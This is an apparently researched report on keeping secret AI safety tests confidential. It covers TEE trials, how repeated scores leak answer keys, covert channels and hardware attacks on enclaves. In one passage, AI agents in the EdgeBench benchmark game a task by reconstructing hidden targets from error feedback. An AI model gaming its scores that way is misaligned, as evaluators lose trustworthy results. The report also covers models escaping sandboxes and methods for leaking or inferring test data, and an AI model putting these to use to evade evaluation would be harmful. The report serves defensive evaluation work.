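AVERI's staff judged the answers themselves, whereas AILuminate normally uses a set of AI models to decide which answers break its rules, according to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*. People may be better at judging difficult cases, and a small test makes human review feasible. But AVERI's results wouldn't be directly comparable with ordinary AILuminate results, even for the same prompts. It is also unclear which criteria the staff applied, since the paper refers to version 1.0 of the benchmark in one place and version 1.4 in another.

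Google's announcement refers readers to the technical paper for the findings, but the paper contains no scores, number of prompts, or examples of the model's answers. It gives little more than the subject of the Singapore test. OpenMined's account has no scores either, so an outsider can't tell how often Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave a harmful answer to either evaluator.

Without scores, we also can't tell whether hiding the prompts changed the outcome. AVERI could have tested this by comparing the rate of harmful answers on the reserve prompts with the rate on AILuminate prompts that had already gone through developers' APIs. If the two sets were equally difficult, a much lower rate on the old prompts would have been evidence that Gemini's results on them were contaminated. If the rates had been the same, evaluators would have had less reason to hide the prompts in this kind of safety test.

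The paper also doesn't establish that the tested model is the one Google offers the public. AVERI could check, within the limits above, which software the TEE ran. A customer who uses Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite through Google's API gets no receipt like the one in the Cambridge design, and must trust Google that the model is the same one.

### Speed, paperwork and larger models

The paper puts the slowdown from the TEE at less than 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post, and the team doesn't report its own measurement. The write-up of the 2024 pilot also relies on an outside figure of under 5%. Schnabl and colleagues much more cautiously expected an overhead of perhaps five times for a version of their system with a protected GPU. The lower figure is more plausible for the protection alone, given the small losses that Asad and Grunseid measured on newer GPUs. Neither figure includes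 the time people spend setting up a test.

Trask and colleagues identify that work, particularly the legal agreements and code review, as the main obstacle, but they don't report how long it took. They hope that checking a TEE will one day be as easy as looking for the padlock in a browser, which is what participants in the pilot had asked for two years earlier. By this measure, the field has made little progress, since staff from five organisations had to cooperate closely to test one small model.

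There is some interest in making this kind of testing more routine. NIST, the US government's standards institute, will use PySyft in a collaboration with OpenMined to run AI evaluations on protected data and models. It expects the results to inform voluntary standards and advice on good practice.

Larger models will need more than one GPU. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2,000 gigabytes, so its weights alone would fill 25 GPUs like the one in the Gemini test. The H100's unencrypted links to other GPUs would then be a weakness. Trask and colleagues name protected clusters of many machines as their next goal, along with software that hides a model's architecture from the evaluator. OpenMined was already working on that software in 2024.

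They also speculate that TEEs could help with tests of dangerous skills, such as hacking. They suggest that if a model tried to change its own weights or escape from its sandbox, the TEE's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt at once. This seems doubtful for the TEEs they used. The hashes record the software as it loads, so a model that altered something afterwards wouldn't change them. The machine would halt only if another program kept measuring the software during the test and the model couldn't tamper with that program.

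## How much of a secret test leaks through its scores?

Even if a TEE hides every question, the developer will usually want to know how its model did. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from Microsoft Research India that can run a secret test in a TEE and posts the result on a public leaderboard. One score reveals very little about the questions. But a developer that can submit hundreds of models gets hundreds of scores, and can design each new model after seeing the last one's score.

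### Scores as counting queries

Rajore and colleagues define accuracy in the usual way. For each of the t questions in a test, z_i is 1 if the model gets question i right and 0 if it doesn't:

accuracy = (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_t) / t

A test score has the same form as the hospital's count of patients with depression. The records are test questions, and the condition is "this model gets it right". The developer chooses the condition by choosing the model, so anyone who can submit models freely can ask counting questions about the test. This is an inference from the formula, and the three TEE trials didn't test it.

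For example, a developer might want to know whether a secret test covers anthrax. It submits its normal model, which gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. It then submits a copy trained to give a wrong answer whenever a question mentions anthrax. If the score drops to 660, the developer knows that at least 40 questions mention anthrax. The journalist in the hospital example subtracted two counts in the same way. Checking the developer's code for network connections wouldn't prevent this, because the behaviour is in the model's weights.

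### How many scores would reveal the answer key?

An exact score on 1,000 questions can take 1,001 different values, so it carries at most log₂(1,001), or about 10 bits (one bit is the answer to one yes/no question). If each question has four options that are equally likely to be right, the answer key holds 2 bits per question, or 2,000 bits in total. The developer therefore needs at least

2,000 / 9.97 ≈ 200.6, so 201 scores

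to learn the whole key, however cleverly it chooses its submissions.

The developer would probably need more scores than that. Random guesses usually get about 250 questions right, and because these scores bunch together, each gives only about 5.8 bits of information. If the developer fixed all its guesses in advance, it would need at least 344 scores. The most obvious method is to start with the same answer to every question and then change one answer at a time, which takes up to 2,001 scores.

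The wording of the questions is much safer than the answer key. At roughly one bit per letter, a 50-word question holds about 250 bits, so recovering the text of all 1,000 questions would take about 25,000 exact scores.

But a developer can get an inflated score without knowing the whole key. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack on machine learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores. The attacker fills in many answer sheets at random and keeps those that score above half. She then answers each question by a majority vote of the sheets she kept. Each of these sheets is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines their small advantages. With 1,000 yes/no questions and 200 random sheets, an attacker who knows nothing about the subject should score about 60%.

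Blum and Hardt tried this on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the leaderboard. On an ordinary leaderboard, the final answers scored much better than chance, but they were right on only about half of the other 8,000 labels.

The limit of 10 bits applies only to a count of right answers. Some tests use finer scores, such as log loss, which depends on how much probability the model assigned to each correct answer. In *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, Whitehill (2017) worked out hidden labels from log-loss scores in the first stage of a cancer screening contest on Kaggle, a competition website. He got a perfect score and ranked fourth of 848 contestants without training a classifier for the task. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (2021) proves that, with exact arithmetic, a single log-loss score can reveal every label. Adding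 noise doesn't always prevent such attacks.

AI agents now find such attacks themselves. One task in *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents on long tasks, was to predict the flow behind a cylinder. The agent received the size of its error on each hidden case. It used these errors as equations to reconstruct the hidden targets over more than 400 submissions. A developer could therefore exploit a test by accident if it told an agent to improve the score and didn't monitor how the agent did it.

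### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, releases a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Suppose the margin is 2 points and the best score so far is 70%. If the next model gets 71.4%, the developer sees 70% again. If it gets 72.6%, the developer sees 72%, because the Ladder also rounds to a multiple of the margin. With this margin, the best score can rise at most 50 times, so a developer that submits thousands of models mostly learns that they didn't beat the previous best by 2 points.

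For k submissions and n questions, the error on an ordinary leaderboard can grow in proportion to √(k/n). The Ladder's error is at most of the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

On a test of 1,000 questions, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by ten and the second by only about 1.1. Blum and Hardt prove the second bound by counting the possible sequences of released scores, which are few enough that a developer is unlikely to find a model that does well only by luck.

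In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) later reduced the error to the order of 1/n^0.4 by adding randomness. Neither version helps much with a very small test. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the original Ladder that causes severe overfitting (tuning to the particular test questions) when the test has few questions.

The reusable holdout relies on differential privacy instead. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a method in which an analyst checks results from her own training data against hidden data. If a result is about the same on both, she learns only that they agree. If they differ, she gets the result on the hidden data with noise added. In a secret AI test, the developer could practise on public questions of the same kind, and the evaluator would check whether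 the score is about the same on the secret ones. The method can handle very many checks, as long as the analyst doesn't overfit too often.

This noise also keeps the scores valid. A differentially private answer hardly depends on any one question, so a developer can't use it to tune a model to particular questions. The Ladder instead limits the total information released, not what the developer learns about each question. Dwork and colleagues point out that even a very short answer can reveal something about one record, which differential privacy prevents.

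Developers may not lose much by getting less feedback. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop models for eight datasets, including ones for image classification and language modelling. Some agents saw the full score for each attempt, while others learned only whether the attempt beat their previous best. The agents that got less feedback did as well or better.

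In one setting, an agent could make 50 attempts, with at most seven improvements. Those improvements could fall among the attempts in about 14 million ways, so learning which attempts improved the score reveals roughly 24 bits of information. Fifty exact scores on the 5,000 hidden examples could reveal up to 614 bits. This is good evidence for using coarse scores when a developer wants to improve a model, but a regulator or customer may need to know how good the model is, not just that it has improved.

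### What happens on real leaderboards

Most people who use a test repeatedly aren't attacking it, and their scores usually remain accurate. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) covers 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle splits the hidden data into a public part, which determines the scores that contestants see, and a private part, which determines the winner. If contestants had tuned their models to the public part, their private scores would be lower than their public ones.

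There was little sign of this, even in a competition with over 35,000 submissions. Among the best submissions, the differences were typically under 1 percentage point. The exceptions mostly had small test sets, such as one with 90 public examples, or a split that wasn't random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum.

Some teams do exploit the scores. In a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, Lubos Motl's team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public leaderboard but came eighth in the final ranking, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) concludes that contestants can easily overfit public leaderboards, but some of its examples are the competitions with the largest gaps between public and final results, so they are weaker evidence of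 what usually happens. In a research programme on detecting hidden backdoors in AI models, the organisers used an extra set of examples to check whether teams had extracted information from the test through repeated submissions. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes no sign that teams had done so.

These results are reassuring for large tests that are used honestly. But secret tests of AI models often have far fewer than 10,000 questions, and a company with billions of dollars at stake has more reason to exploit them than a Kaggle contestant does.

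A developer can also benefit from luck, without learning anything about the questions, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer, let a few companies test many versions privately without publishing every result. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested in a single month before releasing Llama 4.

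To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the experiment with identical copies is still persuasive. The simulations are less persuasive because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

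The same thing would happen with a secret test. If 27 equally good models have a true score of 70% and their errors are independent, the best of them should score about 73% on 1,000 questions. Versions of one model make similar mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related versions need about the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the versions are.

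Yang and Chen also compared models ranked next to each other on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of 394 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be statistically convincing, even assuming nobody had picked the best of several versions. Readers of such a leaderboard already read too much into small differences, so a test owner could make its scores slightly less precise without hiding much reliable information.

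### How much noise would a score need?

Changing one question changes the number of right answers by at most 1, so a test owner can use the Laplace mechanism, as a hospital would for a count of patients. On a test of n questions, the noise in one score has a standard deviation of

√2 / (n × ε)

as a share of all the questions. The score also has a sampling error, because the owner could have picked other questions of the same kind. For a model with a true score of p, this is

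√(p × (1 − p) / n)

This table compares the two for a model with a true score of 70%, in percentage points:

| Questions | Scores sharing a budget of ε = 1 | Noise in each score | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 1 | 2.8 | 6.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 14 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

Protecting a single score with noise adds little error. On a test of 1,000 questions, the noise raises the total error from 1.45 points to 1.46. On a test of 50 questions, where the score is already imprecise, it raises the error from 6.5 points to 7.1.

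If the developer gets a hundred scores on 1,000 questions, each score gets only a hundredth of the privacy budget. The noise is then 14 points, so the developer can't tell a model that scores 70% from one that scores 60%. The slightly weaker (ε, δ) guarantee would reduce the noise to about 5 points if δ is one in a million, but that is still more than most differences between competing models. A test with 10,000 questions could support a hundred scores, but few evaluators can write that many good questions and keep them secret.

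The calculation assumes that one question can't affect the model's answers to the others. A stored-state attack like the one on PINQ would break this assumption, so the TEE has to reset the model after each question, as Google's Recorder system does after each transcript.

If each question belongs to only one category, the owner can also release a separate score for each category without using more of the privacy budget, just as with counts for separate regions. With ten categories of 100 questions, the noise in each score at ε = 1 is 1.4 points, compared with a sampling error of 4.6 points. Adding up the ten noisy counts gives an overall score with 0.45 points of noise instead of 0.14.

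Reporting scores by category, without noise, makes a test much easier to exploit. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attacked four language model benchmarks using saved results from existing models. They built thousands of "routers", programs that use a random rule to decide which of two models answers each question. They then combined the rules that seemed to work into a final router, much as Blum and Hardt's attacker combines her answer sheets.

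In one version of the attack, the attacker saw a router's overall score only when it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a router's category scores unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it in every category. The final router came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 49% of trials with overall scores and 95% with category scores. On one benchmark, HELM Lite, the rates were 1% and 99%.

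The attack took 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others, so a test owner that allows only a few dozen would be much safer. Allouah and Duchi don't know how often ordinary development causes the same problem. They also prove that, in the worst case, the number of questions needed for reliable scores grows exponentially with the number of categories, until it reaches the order of √k for k submissions. To fix this, they propose the Frontier Ladder, which adds noise and releases new category scores only when a model is clearly better under some weighting of the categories.

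### When the secret is the subject of the test

This noise protects single questions, but an evaluator may care more about hiding the test's subject or how it works. In the anthrax example, the score dropped by 40 questions. The noise in one score at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of 1.4 questions, so the developer would still see the drop clearly. The privacy guarantee would hold, because the developer couldn't be sure about any particular question, but the developer would know the test's subject.

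The owner could treat the 40 questions as a single record and add 40 times as much noise. On a test of 1,000 questions, the noise would then be 5.7 points, which might be acceptable for one score. If all 1,000 questions were about anthrax, the noise would be 141 points and the score would be meaningless.

Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020), in *Attribute Privacy*, propose a different guarantee for facts about a whole dataset, such as a hospital's death rate. The data holder first lists pairs of statements that an outsider shouldn't be able to tell apart. For a test, one pair might be "over a tenth of the questions are about anthrax" and "at most a tenth are". It also lists the distributions θ that the data could plausibly have come from. For each pair s₁ and s₂, in both directions, and for any set T of possible outputs, the system M must satisfy

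Pr[M(X) ∈ T | s₁, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X) ∈ T | s₂, θ] + δ

This resembles differential privacy, but the two cases now differ in a fact about the whole dataset X and not in one record.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish between hiding a fact about the data at hand and hiding the process that produced it. A hospital may want to hide how many of its own patients have a disease, even if the national rate is public. A company may want to hide what kind of customer it targets, because that reveals its marketing strategy. Similarly, an evaluator might want to hide the mix of subjects in this year's test, or its method of writing questions, which it will use again next year.

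This is difficult because the data holder has to know how the secret relates to everything else in the data. One of Zhang and colleagues' efficient methods works for averages and similar statistics when the data roughly follow a normal distribution. The most general method is usually too slow to use. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) reduces the burden by requiring the holder to describe only the properties it wants to hide. Even so, an evaluator can hardly predict how the scores of models it hasn't seen will depend on the subject of its test.

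No method can hide a test's subject and still report an informative score if the model would score very differently on other subjects. If a model would score 70% on a general biology test and 20% on one about anthrax, noise that hides which test it took has to cover the 50-point gap, and the score then reveals almost nothing about the model. So although noise protects the answer key well, it is usually a bad way to hide a test's subject.

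### Limiting what the developer can learn

The simplest protection is to release fewer scores. Ten exact scores on 1,000 questions carry at most 100 bits, a twentieth of the answer key. In TRUCE, the test's owner has to agree to each run, so the owner can refuse a developer that submits too many models. *EdgeBench* limited the number of submissions, imposed waiting times, and combined or removed detailed feedback after finding that agents were exploiting their scores. A limit has to cover the whole company, because a developer could otherwise open several accounts. It also restricts honest developers, who may want to test a model many times while they are fixing it.

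A developer can still hide its bad results when submissions are limited. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently and let each company test only a few versions at a time, such as three. They also note that the version on the leaderboard may differ from the one a company offers the public. The Cambridge prototype's public log and receipts could help with both problems. A developer that tested 27 versions would leave 27 entries in the log, and a customer's receipt would show which version she was using. The test's owner would have to count every new hash as another submission.

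Very coarse scores limit the leak. A pass or fail result carries at most 1 bit, so the developer would need at least 2,000 of them to learn the answer key. But rounding to the nearest whole percentage point wouldn't stop Blum and Hardt's attack, which they prove still works if each score is off by up to 1/√n, or about 3 percentage points on a test of 1,000 questions.

The organisers of ARC-AGI, an abstract reasoning test, used the same 100 hidden tasks in four competitions and gave participants about 10,000 scores on them, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024). *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) warns that participants can work out what the hidden tasks are like from how changes to their programs affect the score. The newer version has 120 tasks for scores during a competition and another 120 for the final ranking, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Participants can still tune their programs to the first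 set, but this won't help them much on the second unless the two sets share quirks.

Evaluators can also retire questions after releasing a certain number of scores and write new ones. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) argues that a test should count as leaked as soon as anyone sends it to a model. That seems right for a test sent through a developer's API, but too strict for one in a well-protected TEE, where the questions could stay in use until the scores have revealed too much. New questions make an old answer key useless, but they don't help if the developer has learned what the test is about and the next test covers the same subject. An evaluator whose main secret is the subject may therefore have to withhold the scores.

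## By what other routes can the tests or the model's weights get out?

A test can leak even if the scores are withheld. The developer's program must receive the questions to run the model on them, and it may pass them on some other way. An evaluator who receives the model's answers may learn something about its weights. Both sides also rely on hardware that researchers have broken repeatedly since 2024.

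### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to a service, meaning a program that somebody else wrote. The service might do its job badly, which gives the customer evidence for a complaint, or it might leak the data to the service's owner, which usually leaves no sign. The confinement problem is how to run any program so that it can't leak its input.

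In a confidential test, the customer is the evaluator and the service is the developer's inference code. Suppose a dishonest developer wants to know which questions mention anthrax. Its code could copy those questions into a log that its engineers read, or crash with a particular error message. If the evaluator blocks both, the code could pause for a second before answering them. It could also keep the questions in memory and return them when the developer next uses the machine.

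Lampson found subtler routes. The owner of a service gets a copy of the bill, so the program can encode data in the amount it charges. The program can also slow the whole computer down and speed it up while another program measures the difference. Such a signal is noisy, but the right encoding will get a message through reliably, though slowly.

Small signals add up over a long test. If the inference code can finish each answer after one of eight distinguishable delays, it can leak 3 bits per question, or 3,000 bits over 1,000 questions. A 50-word question takes about 250 bits to encode, so 3,000 bits is enough to leak the full text of 12 questions, or to report whether each of the 1,000 questions covers each of three subjects.

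Cutting the program off from all other programs would help, but Lampson considered this impractical. He proposed instead that the program keep nothing between jobs and call only programs that the customer trusts or has confined. The customer should also fix in advance whatever the owner will be able to observe. An evaluator could fix the bill, for example, by renting the machine for exactly four hours, however long the test takes.

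Leaks through running time are harder to stop. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner thought in a 1975 reply that a system could block leaks through stored data and bills with little overhead, but that hiding timing and system load would slow it down unreasonably. Lampson's alternative, which slows the system less, was to accept a small leak and limit its size.

### Confining code that nobody has read

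*Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) applies these rules inside a TEE. The system lets a company process a user's data with secret code, even if the company also owns the computer. Without reading the code, the user can check an attestation report which shows that it is running inside Ryoan, a published sandbox.

Before loading the company's program, Ryoan inspects its machine code and rejects anything that could reach outside the program's own memory. The program can then use files and the network to prepare itself, since it has not received any private data. Once the data arrives, Ryoan cuts the program off from the operating system and keeps any files it creates only in protected memory. The program can process the data only once, and then Ryoan deletes or resets the program.

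Ryoan also controls the size of the output, because the computer's owner can see how much encrypted data leaves. The user approves a formula for the output size that depends only on the input size, and Ryoan pads or cuts every output to match.

Processing time can still leak some information. Hunt and colleagues describe how a system could make every job take equally long, but they leave this for later work. If a job can end at only eight set times, its finishing time leaks at most 3 bits. They also warn that if the same input is processed repeatedly, a program with access to random numbers could leak a different bit each time, and eventually the whole input.

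If a language model's answers average 300 tokens but can run to 2,000, making each one take as long as the longest would multiply the computing time by almost seven. An evaluator could instead submit the whole test as one job and release nothing until the end. The finishing time would then leak 3 bits for the entire test instead of 3 bits per question. But this works only if the developer can't watch the machine while it runs. Hunt and colleagues didn't try to block signals through the processor's cache, its performance counters or the pattern of memory use, all of which a computer's owner may be able to observe.

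This kind of sandbox would have suited the unchecked Google code in the Gemini test. But Ryoan was a prototype for ordinary processors. It bans programs from generating new code as they run, which language-model software often does, and it cannot confine code on a GPU.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), by Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google, proposed a later design in which the model acts as a trusted go-between. The parties agree on a model, a prompt and a list of permitted outputs. For the earlier question of which millionaire is richer, the model may output only "first" or "second", so even a malicious model could leak just one bit. The model must also retain nothing after each job. Shumailov and colleagues note that GPUs such as the H100 have no mechanism to guarantee this, so an operator may have to switch the power off and on between jobs. They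 also say that full attestation requires sharing all the code and often the model. That rules out developers who keep their models secret, unless they accept a sandbox like Ryoan or the one in the Cambridge prototype.

### Tools, web pages and outside graders

A multiple-choice test needs only a model and an answer key, and both fit in a TEE. Testing an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, is harder because the agent may need to search the web or install software. If it copies part of a question into a search engine, the search company receives that text. A dishonest developer could also train its model to visit a page on the developer's own website whenever a certain subject comes up.

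The evaluator can load copies of web pages and software before the test begins, as Ryoan does with files. But then the agent can find only what the evaluator expected it to need, which makes the test less realistic. Ryoan also forbids loops between confined programs, so that none of them sees the same data twice. An agent creates such a loop when it calls a tool, reads the result and calls the tool again, so the agent and all its tools would have to run as a single program.

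Outside graders can also expose the tests. Many tests use a second AI model to judge written answers, and if the evaluator reaches that model through an API, the model's owner receives the questions and answers. ANSSI makes the same point about cloud services: if a customer's protected program passes data to the provider's other services, the customer has to trust the provider's whole environment, which removes most of the benefit of a TEE.

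Sealing a grader is easier than sealing a set of tools, because the data moves in one direction, from the model to the grader to the evaluator. Ryoan supports such chains. An evaluator could run an open-weight grader in the same TEE or in a second one, though this would take more GPU memory. If only a secret model can grade the answers well enough, its owner becomes a third party with weights to protect.

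### How answers can reveal weights

The evaluator can also be dishonest. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that protecting a model's weights includes defending against people who try to work them out from the running model.

Ordinary text answers can hold only a tiny fraction of a large model's weights. A thousand answers of 2,000 characters come to about 2 megabytes, while a trillion-parameter model takes up about 2,000 gigabytes, a million times as much. Even if the evaluator's scoring code copied raw weights into every answer, it would get only a millionth of the model. A limit on the total size of the output is therefore a strong defence for the weights, but it doesn't protect the test questions, since 2 megabytes could hold 1,000 short questions several times over.

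Token probabilities reveal more about the model's design. In the last step of a typical language model, the software multiplies a list of d internal numbers, h, by a table of weights, W, to get a score for every token the model could produce next:

scores = W × h

The software then converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose there are 100,000 possible tokens and d is 4,096. Each prompt gives a list of 100,000 scores, but all these lists are combinations of the same 4,096 columns of W. An evaluator who collects a few thousand complete lists can count how many of them are linearly independent, which reveals d. She can also recover W, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. This does not reveal the other layers. Releasing only the few most likely tokens, or rounding their probabilities, makes d and W harder to recover.

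Activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers, are more dangerous. Researchers use them to study how a model reaches its answers. Many layers include a step of the form y = A × x, where A is a table of weights. An evaluator who sees enough pairs of x and y can solve for A. If x and y are lists of 4,096 numbers each, A has about 16.8 million weights, and 4,096 independent pairs determine all of them, apart from rounding errors. One long text could supply that many, because the model computes a new pair for every token.

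The two lists together contain twice as many numbers as A, so a size limit would stop this too, but it would also stop much legitimate research. A better solution is to let the evaluator's program analyse the activations inside the TEE and release only a small result, such as how well the activations predict whether the model is lying.

Small secrets are harder to protect than the weights. A description of a model's architecture fits on one page, and a limit on output size won't stop it from leaking, so someone has to check what the evaluator's program returns.

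Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report on securing model weights. For models with dangerous capabilities, the report strongly recommends TEEs but requires them to withstand physical attacks. The processors in the trials so far don't meet that requirement.

### Attacks with physical access

Between December 2024 and September 2026, researchers published five attacks that use cheap parts and require access to a server's memory modules. Four of them use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. DDR4 and DDR5 are the older and newer types of server memory.

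| Attack | Published | Cost of parts | Protection broken | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | December 2024 | $10 | AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Data from protected memory |
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | Up to $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Protected data and false attestation |
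| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Intel attestation keys; secret keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Protected memory and false attestation on TDX; interference on AMD |

SGX is Intel's older technology, which protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines.

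The BadRAM attack uses a memory module that reports a false size, according to SecurityWeek. AMD's bulletin, *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* (2024), rates the flaw as medium severity and lists two generations of its EPYC server processors as affected. AMD released new firmware, and AMD's attestation reports now show whether the server has checked for the problem, so a customer can refuse to send secrets to a server that hasn't run this check.

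The later attacks have no such fix. Battering RAM showed that the hardware was still vulnerable after the BadRAM patches. KU Leuven, where several of the attack's creators work, says it leaves no trace. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, puts the cost of the two DDR4 interposers at $50 to $1,000.

TEE.fail does the most damage to attestation. It exploits a shortcut in how servers encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an attacker who watches the memory can learn to recognise secrets. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, report that they extracted an attestation key from an Intel server that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With this key, they could sign a report about any software on any computer. They also passed off an NVIDIA GPU's report from another machine as their own, and ran an unprotected language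 model application that appeared to be in a TEE. Earlier researchers had estimated that the equipment for watching memory cost about $170,000.

The attacker also has to control the server's operating system, and the attack takes about three minutes (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). Neither would be much of an obstacle for the company that owns the server.

The attack in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) is cheaper and even better suited to an insider. The team built a board that makes the server lose selected changes to its memory, so the processor continues with old data. Someone has to visit the server once to install the board, and the rest happens in software. On Intel TDX, the team could switch another customer's protected machine into debugging mode and read its memory, while its attestation still looked normal. They could also start a machine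 with a hidden backdoor and give it the attestation of a trusted one. An optional, stronger memory setting blocks the first attack but not the second. One team member works at Google, whose test of Gemini on a TDX server had been announced the month before.

The chipmakers still exclude physical attacks from their promises. After TEE.fail, AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no countermeasures. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the 4th and 5th generations of its Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected, and likewise calls the attack out of scope. Chuang and colleagues write that Intel can't fix existing processors with an update, because the encryption is built into the hardware. An older form of SGX for personal computers varied its encryption with each write to memory, but it could protect only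 512 megabytes, compared with a terabyte on servers. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes that organisations vouch for particular TEEs, concludes that waiting for better hardware isn't realistic.

The exclusion makes sense for a customer who mainly fears hackers, but much less for one who fears the company that owns the building. A technical primer, *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), points out that the same company usually owns the hardware and runs the software on it. SEV-SNP is designed for customers who distrust that company's software but trust the company not to tamper with the machine.

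### Attacks through software alone

Physical guards wouldn't stop every attack. According to Tom's Hardware, researchers in 2026 described an attack called Fabricked, in which a malicious cloud company breaks AMD's protection without physical access to the server and without running code in the customer's virtual machine. *Mior* (2026) describes a second attack of this kind, which lets the operator read and change protected memory or forge valid attestation reports. Both attacks interfere with how an AMD processor sets up its protections at startup.

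*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another weakness in attestation. It shows that software alone can extract the secret seed from which an older EPYC processor derives its signing key for each firmware version. Anyone with the seed could presumably produce the signatures of an updated server.

Other attacks observe or disturb a program without breaking attestation. *SKYFALL* recovers data that AMD processors leave in their caches. CISPA's *StackWarp* (2026) reports an attack that threatens the integrity of protected machines on five generations of AMD processors, so an attacker could in principle alter a test as well as read it. *TDXRay* traces which parts of memory a program uses under Intel TDX. This could matter for secret prompts, because software that looks up each word in a table uses a different part of memory for each one. The researchers warned Google, Anthropic,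 OpenAI and three other companies in November 2025. A blog timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by watching encrypted memory.

AMD rated StackWarp as low severity and told SecurityWeek that patches for its server processors had been available since July 2025, six months before the flaw became public. It responded to *TDXRay* by saying that such tracing is a known technique outside SEV-SNP's threat model, and that developers should write programs whose behaviour doesn't depend on secrets. For Mior and SKYFALL, AMD lists fixes dated 12 August 2026, but according to The Hacker News, it planned to send server makers the remaining firmware only in November for SKYFALL and December for Mior. Until a server has all the updates, its operator may still be able to exploit the flaws.

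Even if the processor is sound, the evaluator may be talking to the wrong machine. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led research on the protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can divert the connection, so that a customer checks a genuine server but encrypts data for a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Affected products included Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp.

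### ANSSI's view of the remaining risk

In October 2025, before most of these attacks appeared, ANSSI published its advice against relying on a TEE run by a hostile provider. It also noted that none of the main TEE technologies for remote computing had passed an evaluation under Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products, and that researchers had regularly defeated them for ten years. It told users to plan for the protection to fail and to check firmware versions in every report. It advised those who face a hostile provider to move to one they trust, or to use their own hardware in a building they control. TEE.fail appeared four weeks later, and the attacks of 2026 have made this advice look more justified.

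### When the developer owns the machine

Because Google had all three roles in the Gemini test, the usual assumption that the cloud company and the chipmaker won't collude didn't protect the evaluators. This table shows how a dishonest developer could try to read the questions under different arrangements:

| Who runs the machine | Who checks the attestation | What the developer would need |
|---|---|---|
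| Developer | Developer | To approve the wrong software |
| Developer | Evaluator | A hardware attack or an unpatched flaw |
| Neutral host | Evaluator | Help from the host or its staff, or a break-in |
| Evaluator | Evaluator | A hidden signal from its inference code |

A hidden signal is possible in every row, but in the first two the developer can also watch the machine to receive it.

Nothing suggests that Google attempted any of this, and a large company that tried it would risk its reputation if an employee reported it. But the attack would be cheap and hard to detect, and a few employees could carry it out. A TEE on the developer's own servers therefore gives the test's owner little protection against a developer determined to cheat.

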